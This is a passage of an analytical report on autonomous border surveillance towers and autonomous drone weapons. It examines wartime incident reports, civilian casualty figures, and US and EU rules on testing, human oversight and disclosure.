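The investigator would also need to know where the person was at the time, and phone data can show this more precisely than a medical examiner can. The times of Gómez Hernández's voice messages and any location data from her phone would narrow the search of a tower's records to one afternoon.

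These records would be cheap to store. If a tower registers 50,000 moving objects a day, as in the earlier example, and the software writes 200 characters about each, the log grows by 10 megabytes a day, or under 4 gigabytes a year. The log would contain times, positions, labels and scores but no pictures, so keeping it for years would intrude less on people who live nearby than keeping video would. CBP could also suspend the deletion of pictures from every tower within range as soon as someone reports a person missing, without waiting for a body to be found.

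## Incident reports from war

Armies usually investigate their disasters, but CBP has apparently never investigated the deaths near its towers. Military inquiries, UN investigations and press reports from recent wars therefore provide details that are missing at the border, such as who received a warning and how they interpreted it. In most of these cases, people watched the screens and flew the drones themselves, so the cases are better evidence of how people act on surveillance than of how often autonomous software errs.

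### The Gaza border, 7 October 2023

Israel had built a $1.1 billion barrier, above and below ground, along its 40-mile border with Gaza. The barrier had radar, cameras, other sensors and remote-controlled weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*. Soldiers called lookouts watched the camera feeds from outposts along the fence. On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, attacked under a barrage of rockets. The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* reports that Hamas drones and snipers quickly disabled the cameras and guns while the rockets drove soldiers into shelter. The attackers killed some 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages, according to The Media Line's *IDF Publishes Probe Into October 7 Attack on Kerem Shalom*.

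A dense network of towers withstands ordinary breakdowns well. If each of 20 towers were out of order 6 per cent of the time, as CBP's availability standard allows, and they failed independently, the chance of at least ten being down at once would be about one in 16 million. But an attacker who finds a weakness that all the towers share can disable that many in minutes.

The attackers also reached the lookouts who operated the cameras, and any camera still working at one border outpost was left without operators. According to Israel National News, the attackers there abducted seven female observers and set fire to barracks where they had trapped 22 soldiers, 15 of whom died.

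More sensors would not have corrected the earlier mistakes, because the army had already received warnings. An official summary quoted by JNS concludes that the attack "did not emerge from a vacuum or a lack of information". According to Israel National News, an army inquiry under Colonel Barak Cohen found that lookouts had reported unusual movements along the border. Their reports reached the divisional command, its intelligence officer and the regional commanders, who failed to interpret them. The Jerusalem Post reports that Hamas tested its plan a week before the attack by blowing up a beam critical to the fence, and the army did not respond.

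Confidence in the barrier also led the army to station fewer troops along the border, according to Ynetnews. CBP also says its towers reduce the number of agents it needs, though in Arizona the likely result of having too few agents is an unanswered alert rather than an invasion.

A panel later reviewed the army's inquiries into its own conduct and rated nine as thorough, 11 as partial and five as unfit to learn from, Ynetnews reports. It rated the inquiry into how the army planned to defend the Gaza border as thorough, so the finding about troop numbers is fairly secure. It rated the work on drones and paragliders as partial and the inquiry into the night before the attack as unfit. Who dismissed which warning that night is therefore much less certain than the fact that warnings existed.

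### Kabul, 29 August 2021

During the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US strike cell in Qatar was looking for people who might attack the evacuation. It mistook an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, for a threat and followed his car around Kabul, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. The surveillance lasted eight hours (The Intercept, 2021). People interpreted the video and launched the missile, which killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children. The youngest child was two, according to the list published by CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war.

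Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the official review and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. It differs from the automation bias in the aircraft experiments because here people formed the mistaken first opinion.

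A hypothetical calculation shows why eight hours of video did not help. Suppose the odds that a certain driver is an attacker are 1 to 1,000, and analysts see him do ten slightly suspicious things, such as loading containers into his car. If the acts are independent and each is twice as likely for an attacker as for anyone else, together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes him slightly more likely than not to be an attacker. But analysts who have already made up their minds would find almost any errand suspicious. If they would have reported ten suspicious acts for an innocent man too, their reports are not evidence, and the odds stay at 1 to 1,000 however long they watch.

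The team also missed a child who was visible in footage of the compound two minutes before the launch, according to CBS News. Said pointed out that he had weeks to study the data while the team had hours, as Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports. That is a fair defence of the people who missed the child, but a weaker defence of the identification, which the team had most of a working day to question.

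Nobody disputes the deaths or the mistaken identity. The explanation is harder to check because Said's full report is classified and the Pentagon released only a one-page summary, according to Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report*. Said warned against drawing wider conclusions from a strike carried out in haste and under threat. One case cannot establish how often such strikes go wrong, but this one shows that long observation does not guarantee a correct identification.

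### Swarms in combat

Israel reported a swarm strike in Gaza in 2021, which Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* mentions among the forerunners of Ukraine's swarms. The claim comes from the attacker and does not by itself establish that the drones divided the work among themselves, as a swarm must, or that a person approved each strike.

The evidence from Ukraine is better. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units were routinely using software from a local company, Swarmer. An anonymous officer said his unit had used it more than a hundred times, usually with one drone to scout and two carrying small bombs to hit a Russian trench, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces*. Other units had flown up to eight drones together, and the company had tested 25. At one point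 the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025).

The number of missions is much less certain. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the Ukrainian arms industry, reports more than 100,000 missions with Swarmer's technology since April 2024. About a thousand units would need a record like the officer's to reach that total, so it probably includes flights by single drones or other uses of the software. Ukraine's Arms Monitor also found that specialist outlets disagreed on whether swarms were being tested, used occasionally or used routinely. Russia may have similar swarms, but the drone analyst David Hambling told Forces News that he had seen no solid evidence of them.

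Swarmer says that a human authorises the final strike, according to United24 Media. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that an operator marks the area and the drones then decide when to attack and which of them will strike. Forces News reports that the drones pick individual targets after a person has approved the attack. These accounts are compatible if the human approves the attack as a whole and not each target.

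The difference may be small for a trench that soldiers have occupied for weeks, but it matters more for a wide area or a long flight. If the drones arrive ten minutes after the approval, a medic or a villager could have walked in from well outside the area the operator looked at, and whether the drones attacked them would depend entirely on how the software classified them.

### Two claims of autonomous killing

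A UN panel of experts reported on fighting near Tripoli in March 2020, when forces allied with the Libyan government attacked retreating troops with Turkish equipment. This included the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives onto its target. Headlines in 2021 drew on the report to suggest that a machine in Libya had already killed without human approval. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the relevant paragraphs, which establish much less than that.

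The panel wrote that the troops were "hunted down" by "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", which leaves open which of them attacked whom. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to be able to attack without a data link. But this describes what the drone can do, and an operator can also fly a Kargu-2 by hand (KPBS, 2021). Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst who thinks the panel strongly implied autonomous use, concedes that a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside in either mode.

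The evidence of a death is weaker still. The panel's phrase "significant casualties" most naturally refers to destroyed vehicles, because in the full paragraph it comes between a mention of Pantsir anti-aircraft systems and a description of how their crews used them to avoid jamming. The Verge, in an article that Rešlová also reprints, read the phrase as referring to the retreating troops. Missiles and howitzers were also firing in the battle, so even a confirmed death near a Kargu-2 could have had another cause.

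In June 2026, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, whose company supplied the technology, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had once searched a strip of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator mode". According to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then searched for targets with no link to an operator and no video. Piloted drones sent afterwards found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

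If the account is accurate, no human approved any of these strikes. But *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (Інше ТВ, 2026) reports that an unnamed military unit carried out the test and that Kokhanovskyy was not there. Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer questions about it. There was no recording of the attack, so somebody inferred from the wreckage that the ten drones were responsible, although artillery and other drones also kill soldiers on that front. The dates also seem inconsistent, because two years before the interview would be mid-2024, but the account places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the one around Bakhmut took place in 2023.

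Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls the ten drones a swarm, but gives no indication that they shared data or tasks, so they may have been searching separately. Kokhanovskyy said they would destroy everything they found in the area. A drone with that instruction could kill a prisoner or a villager without any classification error, because the people who launched it have already decided to treat everyone there as a target.

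### Pilots who could see their targets

The best-documented harm to civilians came from human pilots who attacked them deliberately, not from software or mistaken identity. *They are hunting us* (2025), by the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, describes how Russian drone pilots across the Dnipro river from the city of Kherson attacked people on foot, on bicycles, in cars and in ambulances from July 2024 onwards. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 people killed and 1,405 injured in two districts by 10 March 2025. Most of the drones were commercial models that soldiers had altered to drop explosives.

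In January 2025 two drones approached a 47-year-old woman who was walking her dog in the settlement of Antonivka. She tried to hide under a bush. The drones dropped explosives on either side of her, and she suffered a concussion and shrapnel wounds. Many of the victims of such attacks were older people who could not move fast enough to escape.

The investigators interviewed 91 people and worked out the exact location of 124 videos. Telegram channels linked to the Russian units had posted the footage from the drones' own cameras, often with music and threats. Most attacks took place in daylight, and the pilots followed people who were visibly civilians before dropping the explosives. The commission concluded that the attacks were deliberate and amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. By October 2025 it had found the same pattern along more than 300 kilometres of the river and added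 the crime of forcible transfer to its findings, according to UN News' *Russian army committing murder in Ukraine* (2025).

These findings are well supported for the attacks the commission examined. They cannot be used to estimate what share of all drone casualties came from deliberate attacks, because the channels chose which videos to post. Russia did not cooperate, and the commission could not corroborate Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians. Both governments deny targeting civilians.

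A separate UN monitoring mission counts casualties from short-range drones regardless of the pilot's intention. United Nations in Ukraine published the mission's annual figures. Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026) gives the half-yearly figures, and Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) gives those for July 2026, the record month.

| Period | Civilians killed by short-range drones | Civilians injured | Average casualties a month |
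|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 | 146 |
| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 | 322 |
| January to June 2025 | 218 | 1,511 | 288 |
| January to June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 | 476 |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 | 821 |

The mission verifies each case, so the true numbers are probably higher. July may also have been exceptional. In October 2026 short-range drones caused about 450 of 2,353 casualties (19 per cent), while missiles and long-range drones caused more than half, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026).

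A better camera or a more accurate classifier might have helped the pilot find the woman in Antonivka under the bush, and would not have protected her.

### Precision against scale

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that software could make war less deadly for civilians. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, set out their case in a 2013 report that Rešlová reprints in part. Supporters compare the machine with the soldier who would otherwise decide, and who can make mistakes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would stop a weapon from making an unlawful attack. Heyns noted that if such a machine did better than people, armies might even have a duty to use it.

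The Kabul strike offers some support for this. Software that checks every frame for people might have marked the child two minutes before the strike, even while the crew was focused on one suspect. Someone would still have had to notice the mark and call off the strike. The software would not have helped with the first mistake. It would have correctly labelled Ahmadi as a person and his car as a car, but such software cannot establish what a man intends to do with the things in his car.

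The opposing argument is that technology that reduces civilian deaths per attack can still increase total deaths if it leads to more attacks. Suppose an army carries out 100 attacks a month and kills 40 civilians. If a machine check halves the deaths per attack, the army kills 20. But if the same technology makes attacks so cheap and fast that the army carries out 300 a month, it kills 60. To keep deaths from rising, the army would have to limit itself to 200 attacks a month.

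McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) warn in *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, published by the Norwegian Refugee Council, that AI systems can propose targets faster than people can properly validate them. Ten analysts working eight hours a day can spend an hour on each of 80 targets. If software proposes 400 targets a day, they have 12 minutes for each, whereas the team that misjudged Ahmadi had eight hours to assess him.

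In the first half of 2026, short-range drones in Ukraine caused 65 per cent more civilian casualties than a year earlier. All weapons together caused 37 per cent more, which implies a rise of about 27 per cent for everything except short-range drones. The drones added to the harm from other weapons and accounted for a little under half of the total increase. This is rough evidence against one version of the precision argument, which holds that accurate small drones replace shells and bombs that kill indiscriminately. If that were the main effect, casualties from other weapons should have fallen as drone casualties rose. However, the war also intensified that year, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened without the drones.

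Drones caused nearly three-quarters of documented civilian deaths in Sudan, according to UN figures from November 2026 reported in Arete News' *Nearly 75% of documented civilian deaths in Sudan are drone strikes* (2026). Because this is a share of deaths, it does not show whether a drone strike kills more or fewer civilians than an artillery attack would have.

This evidence makes the argument from scale the stronger one for drones in general. The use of cheap drones has coincided with many more civilian casualties, and pilots who aimed accurately caused some of them. But almost all of these drones had a human pilot or a fixed destination, so the figures are not evidence that autonomous targeting is less accurate than human targeting. Machine checks could still save civilian lives if an army wants to spare civilians and does not use the time saved to attack more often.

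### Why incidents do not give an error rate

Incident reports can't give an error rate, the share of all attacks that were wrong, because they cover an unknown fraction of the wrong attacks and don't include the total number of attacks. For Swarmer's software, the public has a claimed total of 100,000 missions but no count of mistakes. If one mission in 1,000 had harmed a civilian, there would be 100 such cases, many of them in places no independent investigator can visit.

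Counting incidents can rank two weapons in the wrong order. In this invented example, weapon B is ten times as likely as weapon A to hit a civilian by mistake but appears in only a fifth as many reports.

| | Attacks | Mistakes | True error rate | Share of mistakes reported | Incidents on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon A | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| Weapon B | 500 | 50 | 10% | 20% | 10 |

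Greater autonomy may well lower the share of incidents that becomes public. Small Wars Journal notes that a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. The pilots near Kherson left hundreds of recordings because they had a live video feed and wanted an audience. *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a map of attacks assembled from such open sources. The map helps show where and how attacks happen, but it cannot include attacks that nobody filmed or reported.

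The cause of an incident is often unclear. On 1 December 2026 a drone, or debris from one, crashed in front of a block of flats in Kyiv and damaged its lower floors, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia launches some of most intense daytime attacks on Kyiv since 2022* (2026). The Russian crew may have aimed at the building, or the drone may have missed another target, lost its way because of jamming or come down after a Ukrainian interceptor hit it. Only some of these explanations would involve a drone error.

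Databases of AI incidents add mistakes of their own. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of press reports, describes the Terminator test as the first confirmed case of AI systems killing people in combat, but the Ukrainian government has confirmed none of this. Counting such entries would measure press coverage, so one doubtful claim that many outlets repeated could count for more than a well-investigated strike that few covered.

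An army could measure how often its attacks harm civilians by recording every attack and letting outsiders check a random sample. If they checked 300 attacks and found no civilians harmed, the true rate would probably be below 1 per cent. An attack drone destroys its own computer on impact, so a drone that searches for targets without a radio link would also need a way to save its last pictures before it explodes.

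## What the rules require and what agencies disclose

Few agencies collect such records unless a rule requires it. American and European rules for border systems require tests and human oversight, but they mostly let the agency that runs a tower judge the results and decide what to publish. Weapons rules also require approval by senior officials, but they don't require more disclosure.

### The 2025 spending law

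U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025) makes autonomy a condition of funding for new towers. It gives CBP $6.168 billion for border technology until September 2029, but CBP may not spend any of it on towers along the southwest and northern borders unless it has "tested and accepted" them "to deliver autonomous capabilities". The law defines an autonomous system as one whose software, whether AI or something simpler, is designed to "accurately detect, identify, classify, and track items of interest" in real time. The system must also be able to adjust its operation "without the active engagement of personnel or continuous human command or control".

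The definition sets no numerical threshold for "accurately", and the agency that wants the towers also decides whether they meet it. The definition describes what a machine must be able to do alone. It allows agents to check every alert but does not require them to.

The condition on towers also mentions only the southwest and northern borders, although the money may go to technology on the "southwest, northern, and maritime borders". Read literally, the condition would let CBP use the money to buy a coastal tower that had passed no autonomy test, and most of the 1,497 planned additions are for coastal and maritime areas. A Senate Budget Committee draft used the same wording for the restriction, so a last-minute edit does not explain the omission. CBP may well test its coastal towers anyway. The restriction also does not apply to towers that CBP buys from its ordinary yearly budget.

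Critics at first worried more about competition. A CBP spokesperson confirmed to The Intercept, for *Trump's Big Beautiful Gift to Anduril* (2025), that Anduril was then the only approved vendor, and Maass of EFF said the wording appeared to give the company an exclusive licence. By April 2026, less than a year later, four vendors had passed CBP's autonomy test, according to FedScoop.

### Does an agent's review lower the risk?

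The strictness of a second set of federal rules depends on how much a decision relies on the software. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21. It sets the strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI. According to *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety".

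An agency must test such a system before deployment and assess its impact before and during use. It must also train the people who oversee the system, give them a way to intervene, and offer a remedy or an appeal to anyone affected. It must stop using a system that cannot meet these requirements. None of these duties apply to a tower that the agency classifies outside this category in an inventory like DHS's.

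The argument for classifying towers below high-impact is that people decide how to act on a detection. A tower produces a picture and a label, an agent decides whether to send a patrol, and the patrol decides what to do when it meets the person, so the label alone doesn't send anyone to jail. If everything that prompted a patrol counted as high-impact, even a buried motion sensor with simple software would need an appeals process.

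This is a reasonable argument about arrests, but it depends on the agent's judgement being independent of the label. In the aircraft experiments, people sometimes dropped a correct answer when a machine contradicted them, and a border agent sees the label before forming any answer. CBP could measure the effect by showing 100 unlabelled pictures of calves to one group of agents and the same pictures, wrongly labelled "person", to another. If the first group would send a patrol to 10 of them and the second to 40, the label would account for 30 of the 40 needless patrols. It would then be hard to deny that the label was a principal basis for sending them. If the two numbers were nearly equal, the agency would have good evidence for the lower classification.

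The argument fails completely when the software misses people. If it labels a group of people as cattle, it raises no alert and no agent reviews the label, so the software's output is the only basis for sending nobody to help. The memorandum may not count sending nobody as a "decision or action", but then the rule would not cover the error most likely to kill someone in the desert.

Human review also requires some of the labour that CBP expects the towers to save. An agency that relies on careful human review when it classifies a system's risk can't plan its staffing as if it will hardly need reviewers, unless it shows that a few agents can do the reviewing well.

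The duty to offer an appeal is poorly suited to towers in any case. If a wrong label leads armed agents to stop a rancher, the rancher will probably never learn about the label. The family of someone who died in view of a tower would need records to challenge the failure, and CBP may already have deleted them. An appeal would be useful only if CBP told people when a tower's alert had led to a stop and kept the records long enough for a family to ask for them.

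### Who checks the tower programme

In October 2025, DHS decided to dissolve the office that oversaw all its major purchases. According to GAO, officials said that some of the office's duties had moved elsewhere in the department, but in January 2026 they did not know how much oversight DHS would continue to provide. In May, officials reported that at least one part of the office was back.

CBP ordered more than 200 towers from Anduril in December, between those two dates. The officials who took over some of the office's duties may have reviewed the order. Someone should also have checked it then against DHS's limit of 175 extra towers, but it is unclear from GAO's account whose job that was.

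Of the 27 large programmes that GAO reviewed, 19 had approved goals for cost, schedule and performance. Eighteen of the 19 were meeting their goals, but 15 had revised them at least once. The other eight programmes had not reached the stage at which DHS requires approval. The tower programme is presumably one of these eight because it has no approved baseline, even though it has about 800 towers in the field.

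The evidence on privacy is thinner. According to The Intercept, GAO found in 2024 that the tower programme "failed to address all six" of the main privacy protections it was supposed to have, which could mean that it addressed none of them or only some. One of the six limits DHS to personal information that is "directly relevant and necessary" to a stated purpose. A tower can meet that rule fairly easily on an empty ridge, but not above a town, where it will record hundreds of people who have nothing to do with smuggling.

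CBP has also not made clear how long it may keep the pictures used to train the software. In 2020 it said it would agree on a deletion schedule for them with the National Archives. When EFF asked the Archives for records of those discussions, the Archives replied that it had none, and CBP has not produced any either. Officials may have talked without leaving a record, but no schedule has been found that would limit how long CBP keeps the pictures.

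In September 2026 Delia Ramirez, a Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, announced the Reimagining Safety Act, a bill to end the programme on the southern border. Newsroom America reported on 23 September that her office had not yet released the text. The bill is part of a plan to replace DHS with a Department of Community Safety and move functions such as disaster relief and airport screening to other agencies. It will be hard to pass in Congress, where some Democrats would rather reform DHS than dismantle it.

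Without the text, it isn't clear whether CBP would have to take down existing towers or only stop buying new ones. Removing them would end their surveillance of people who live nearby. But the patrols and walls that also push migrants onto harder routes would remain, and someone who collapsed in the desert would lose whatever chance of rescue a tower gave them. A narrower law could require CBP to log every alert and investigate every death within a tower's view. That would cost far less and would produce the evidence needed to decide whether to keep the towers.

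### San Clemente

The best-documented dispute over a single tower concerns San Clemente, a Californian city of 62,000 people. In February 2025, Steve Knoblock, then mayor, proposed that residents run a camera system to look for pangas, the small open boats that smugglers use. His colleagues did not support that plan but told the city manager to approach CBP, according to the Los Angeles Times article *San Clemente approves Border Protection surveillance tower to monitor its seas* (2026).

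CBP proposed a $1 million tower at a reservoir on a ridge above San Clemente. Under the first draft of the lease, the city would have paid for the electricity, and agents would have watched the video from Long Beach, according to Voice of OC's *San Clemente Eyes Installing Border Patrol Cameras to Look for Panga Boats* (2025). Rick Loeffler, a councilman and former police officer, objected in November that the draft "leaves too many openings". The council sent city staff back to negotiate.

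San Clemente got better terms on money than on privacy. CBP agreed to pay for the electricity and a single fee of $10. Farzan reports in *San Clemente approves controversial Border Patrol agreement to deploy coastal surveillance cameras* that the lease runs for five years with three options to renew for five more, which is why other reports call it a 20-year lease. CBP rejected the city's proposed ban on watching neighbourhoods and refused to put its promise to avoid homes in the contract. It argued that a binding limit would defeat the tower's purpose by stopping agents from following smugglers ashore.

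The council approved the lease on 20 January 2026 by three votes to one, with one abstention. Loeffler, by then mayor, voted for it. Knoblock told Buono (2026), in *San Clemente approves high-powered Border Patrol camera to monitor panga boats*, that the boats endanger the people being smuggled as well as the city. Another supporter, Victor Cabral, said that mobile phone companies collect more data on residents than the tower would. Even if that is true, residents can leave their phones at home but can't opt out of a tower on the ridge. The case for urgency was also weak, because landings in the city showed no statistically significant increase from the year before.

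Much of the debate was about how anyone would find out if CBP broke its promises. Loeffler said the city would know about a privacy problem if it saw one. Mark Enmeier, who cast the vote against, asked, "How will we know?" City staff had asked whether a representative could watch the system in use. CBP replied that the display was proprietary and required special clearance, but that the agency might occasionally share screenshots, Voice of OC (2026) reports.

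Screenshots would be a poor check. Suppose the camera pointed at homes 1 per cent of the time, or over 14 minutes a day. Twelve screenshots a year, taken at random moments, would have only an 11 per cent chance of including one that showed a home. CBP would also choose when to take them.

The city wanted a camera that was unable to watch homes, but CBP offered to set the camera to avoid them. The lens can still turn towards any house in its line of sight, and an operator can lift the restriction without anyone in the city noticing. To make the camera unable to watch homes, engineers would have to physically block it, for example with a metal stop that keeps it from turning inland or an opaque panel below the lens.

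Because the city lies between the ridge and the sea, a stop alone would not keep it out of the picture. Suppose the camera is 150 metres above sea level and the beach is 2.4 km away. The camera would look down 3.6 degrees to see the waterline, and less steeply to see anything further out. The example camera used for the other towers has a vertical field of view of 2 degrees. If it were centred on a boat 10 km away, the picture would contain only sea and sky. If it were centred on a boat 100 metres from the beach, the picture would also include the last 460 metres of the city. At that distance a person in a garden would be about 13 pixels tall, which is too few to recognise a face but enough to show when somebody leaves a particular house each morning.

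A panel that blocked everything steeper than 3.6 degrees would hide homes near sea level and leave the whole surface of the water in view. Houses on higher ground might stick up above the panel's edge, so an engineer would have to survey the slope first. The panel would have almost no effect on CBP's search for boats, but it would stop the camera from following people up the beach and into the streets, an ability CBP refused to give up.

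A less drastic option would keep that ability and let the city check how CBP used it. The tower could record the camera's direction every second and send the city that log without any pictures. City staff could compare the log with a map, count the minutes the camera pointed at homes, and ask CBP which smuggling case each period belonged to. The log would not include the display that CBP calls proprietary. It could reveal where agents were looking during a live operation, but CBP could avoid that by sending it a month late.

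The tower may not have gone up quickly, since a resident's letter of 28 May in the Los Angeles Times' *Security cameras are an invasion of privacy* (2026) still described it as proposed. The privacy group Oakland Privacy believes it would be the first Anduril tower in a densely populated area away from the Mexican border, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP seeks to install surveillance tower in populous CA city* (2026).

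Border towns have had such towers for longer. Anduril towers stand in public parks in Laredo and Roma, Texas, and EFF describes one outside a caravan park in Mission, Texas, that could not monitor the border without also recording the community. In Calexico, California, CBP has run a tower in a public park for almost two decades. Organisers asked the council to find out what data the tower collected and to limit its use, but in May 2024 the council voted two to one to renew the lease, according to inewsource (2024).

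In both Californian cities, the lease was the residents' best chance to set a limit, because CBP needed the city's land. The city loses that bargaining power if CBP finds a willing private owner nearby, which may be why councils settle for a promise.

### Human judgement over weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, though people often read it that way. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it allows such weapons if they pass review.

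The 2023 version requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The weapons must undergo realistic tests. They must also complete an attack within the time and area their commander intended, or else break it off or get input from an operator. This limit would matter for a swarm, since a drone that searches for an hour may encounter people who were not nearby when the commander approved the mission.

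Defenders of the word "appropriate" point out that one rule cannot fit every weapon. A ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, while a team watching a house has hours. But an outsider can hardly ever show that a level of judgement was inappropriate. In the earlier example, a swarm of 100 drones needed 2.5 reviewers to keep up with its requests for review. The directive sets no ratio of reviewers to drones, so a commander could assign one reviewer and call that appropriate.

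The law of war sets firmer duties, which apply to any weapon. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is not civilian. They must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. The United States never joined the protocol, but it accepts the duties to distinguish and take precautions as binding.

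In the swarm example, three independent reports that a man was armed left a 12 per cent chance that he was not. Software can calculate that figure, but the law does not set a percentage at which an attacker may stop doubting. Even certainty that the man had a rifle would not show that he was a lawful target, since a farmer may own one. A commander who sends drones to destroy everything in a strip of land has to establish beforehand that no civilians are in it, because nobody can do so afterwards.

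These duties also require only what was feasible at the time. The Air Force review of the Kabul strike found no violation of the law, although the strike killed ten civilians. An army can therefore obey the law and still regularly kill the wrong people, which is why the Pentagon set up a separate programme in 2022 to reduce civilian harm. The programme included staff to study where civilians were likely to be, measures against confirmation bias, and better records of the harm done, all of which would have been relevant in Kabul.

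In 2025 the Pentagon cut the programme and moved to close its main centre. Congress had written the centre into law, so officials cannot abolish it on their own, but they can leave it without the staff to do its work. The cuts reduced the number of people whose job was to find out how often attacks harm civilians, at a time when armies were buying systems that can attack more often. They did not change anyone's legal duties.

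Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on binding rules. A group of government experts has a mandate to work out the elements of a possible agreement and report to a treaty review conference in 2026. Its drafts would ban weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and limit the rest, for example in where and for how long they may operate. The group decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, supported further talks by 166 votes to 3, with Russia among those against. But the resolution isn't binding, so the armies most likely to field swarms can ignore it.

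### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to naming the towers. It lists as high-risk any AI that public authorities use in border control for "detecting, recognising or identifying natural persons", except to check travel documents. A tower that detects people on foot fits that description even if it never recognises a face, so having an agent review its alerts would not by itself take it out of the high-risk class. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, and a maker might argue that an alert is preparatory.

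The Act also provides for failures of human oversight. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system understand its limits, can disregard or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Awareness may be a weak remedy, though, because an agent who knows about the bias still sees the label before answering. Hiding the label until the agent has answered would be a more convincing way to comply.

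Other articles deal directly with problems seen at the US border. Makers have to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and authorities have to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An investigator might be able to use such a log to tell whether the system missed someone or nobody responded to its alert. Six months may be too short, because remains in the desert can lie undiscovered for longer. The public would see little of this information, because the accuracy figures go to the buyer and authorities register border systems in a part of the EU database that is closed to the public.

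The duties for this class of system were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards for compliance were not ready, which is a fair reason for makers to want more time. In the meantime, however, border authorities can install towers without the tests and logs that the Act will require.

### One tower under two sets of rules

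The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same system for both border control and defence, the Act covers the border use but not the military one. In the United States, the OMB memorandum similarly excludes national security systems, including equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a tower used only for surveillance.

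| Use of the tower | Main rules for its software | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Alerting a US border patrol | 2025 spending law, OMB memorandum | An inventory entry without error rates |
| Directing a Pentagon interceptor | Directive 3000.09, law of war | The policy, but rarely test results |
| Alerting an EU border patrol from December 2027 | AI Act | Little, as the register entry is not public |
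| Directing an EU country's weapon | Law of war, national rules | Depends on the country |

The Kuwait package, which combines Sentry towers with interceptor drones, shows that these rules can leave large gaps. Neither the OMB memorandum nor the Pentagon's directive applies to Kuwait's forces, although the law of war does. Even an American base with the same equipment might not need the senior review, because the 2023 directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases against sudden attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. This exemption makes sense when a drone will arrive in 20 seconds, but if the tower mistakes a light aircraft for a drone, the system would be targeting an aircraft with a person inside.

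Different rules apply once someone connects a tower to a weapon, but by then the maker has trained the software and the first buyer has accepted it. Weapons reviewers would want to know how often the software mistakes a calf for a person, or one kind of aircraft for another, and at what threshold. CBP has the most experience with these towers, but no US rule requires it to publish error rates. The reviewers would have to retest the software from scratch on the kind of terrain where the weapon will be used. If they relied on CBP's acceptance instead, they would be using a test that has no public pass mark and was not designed for weapons.
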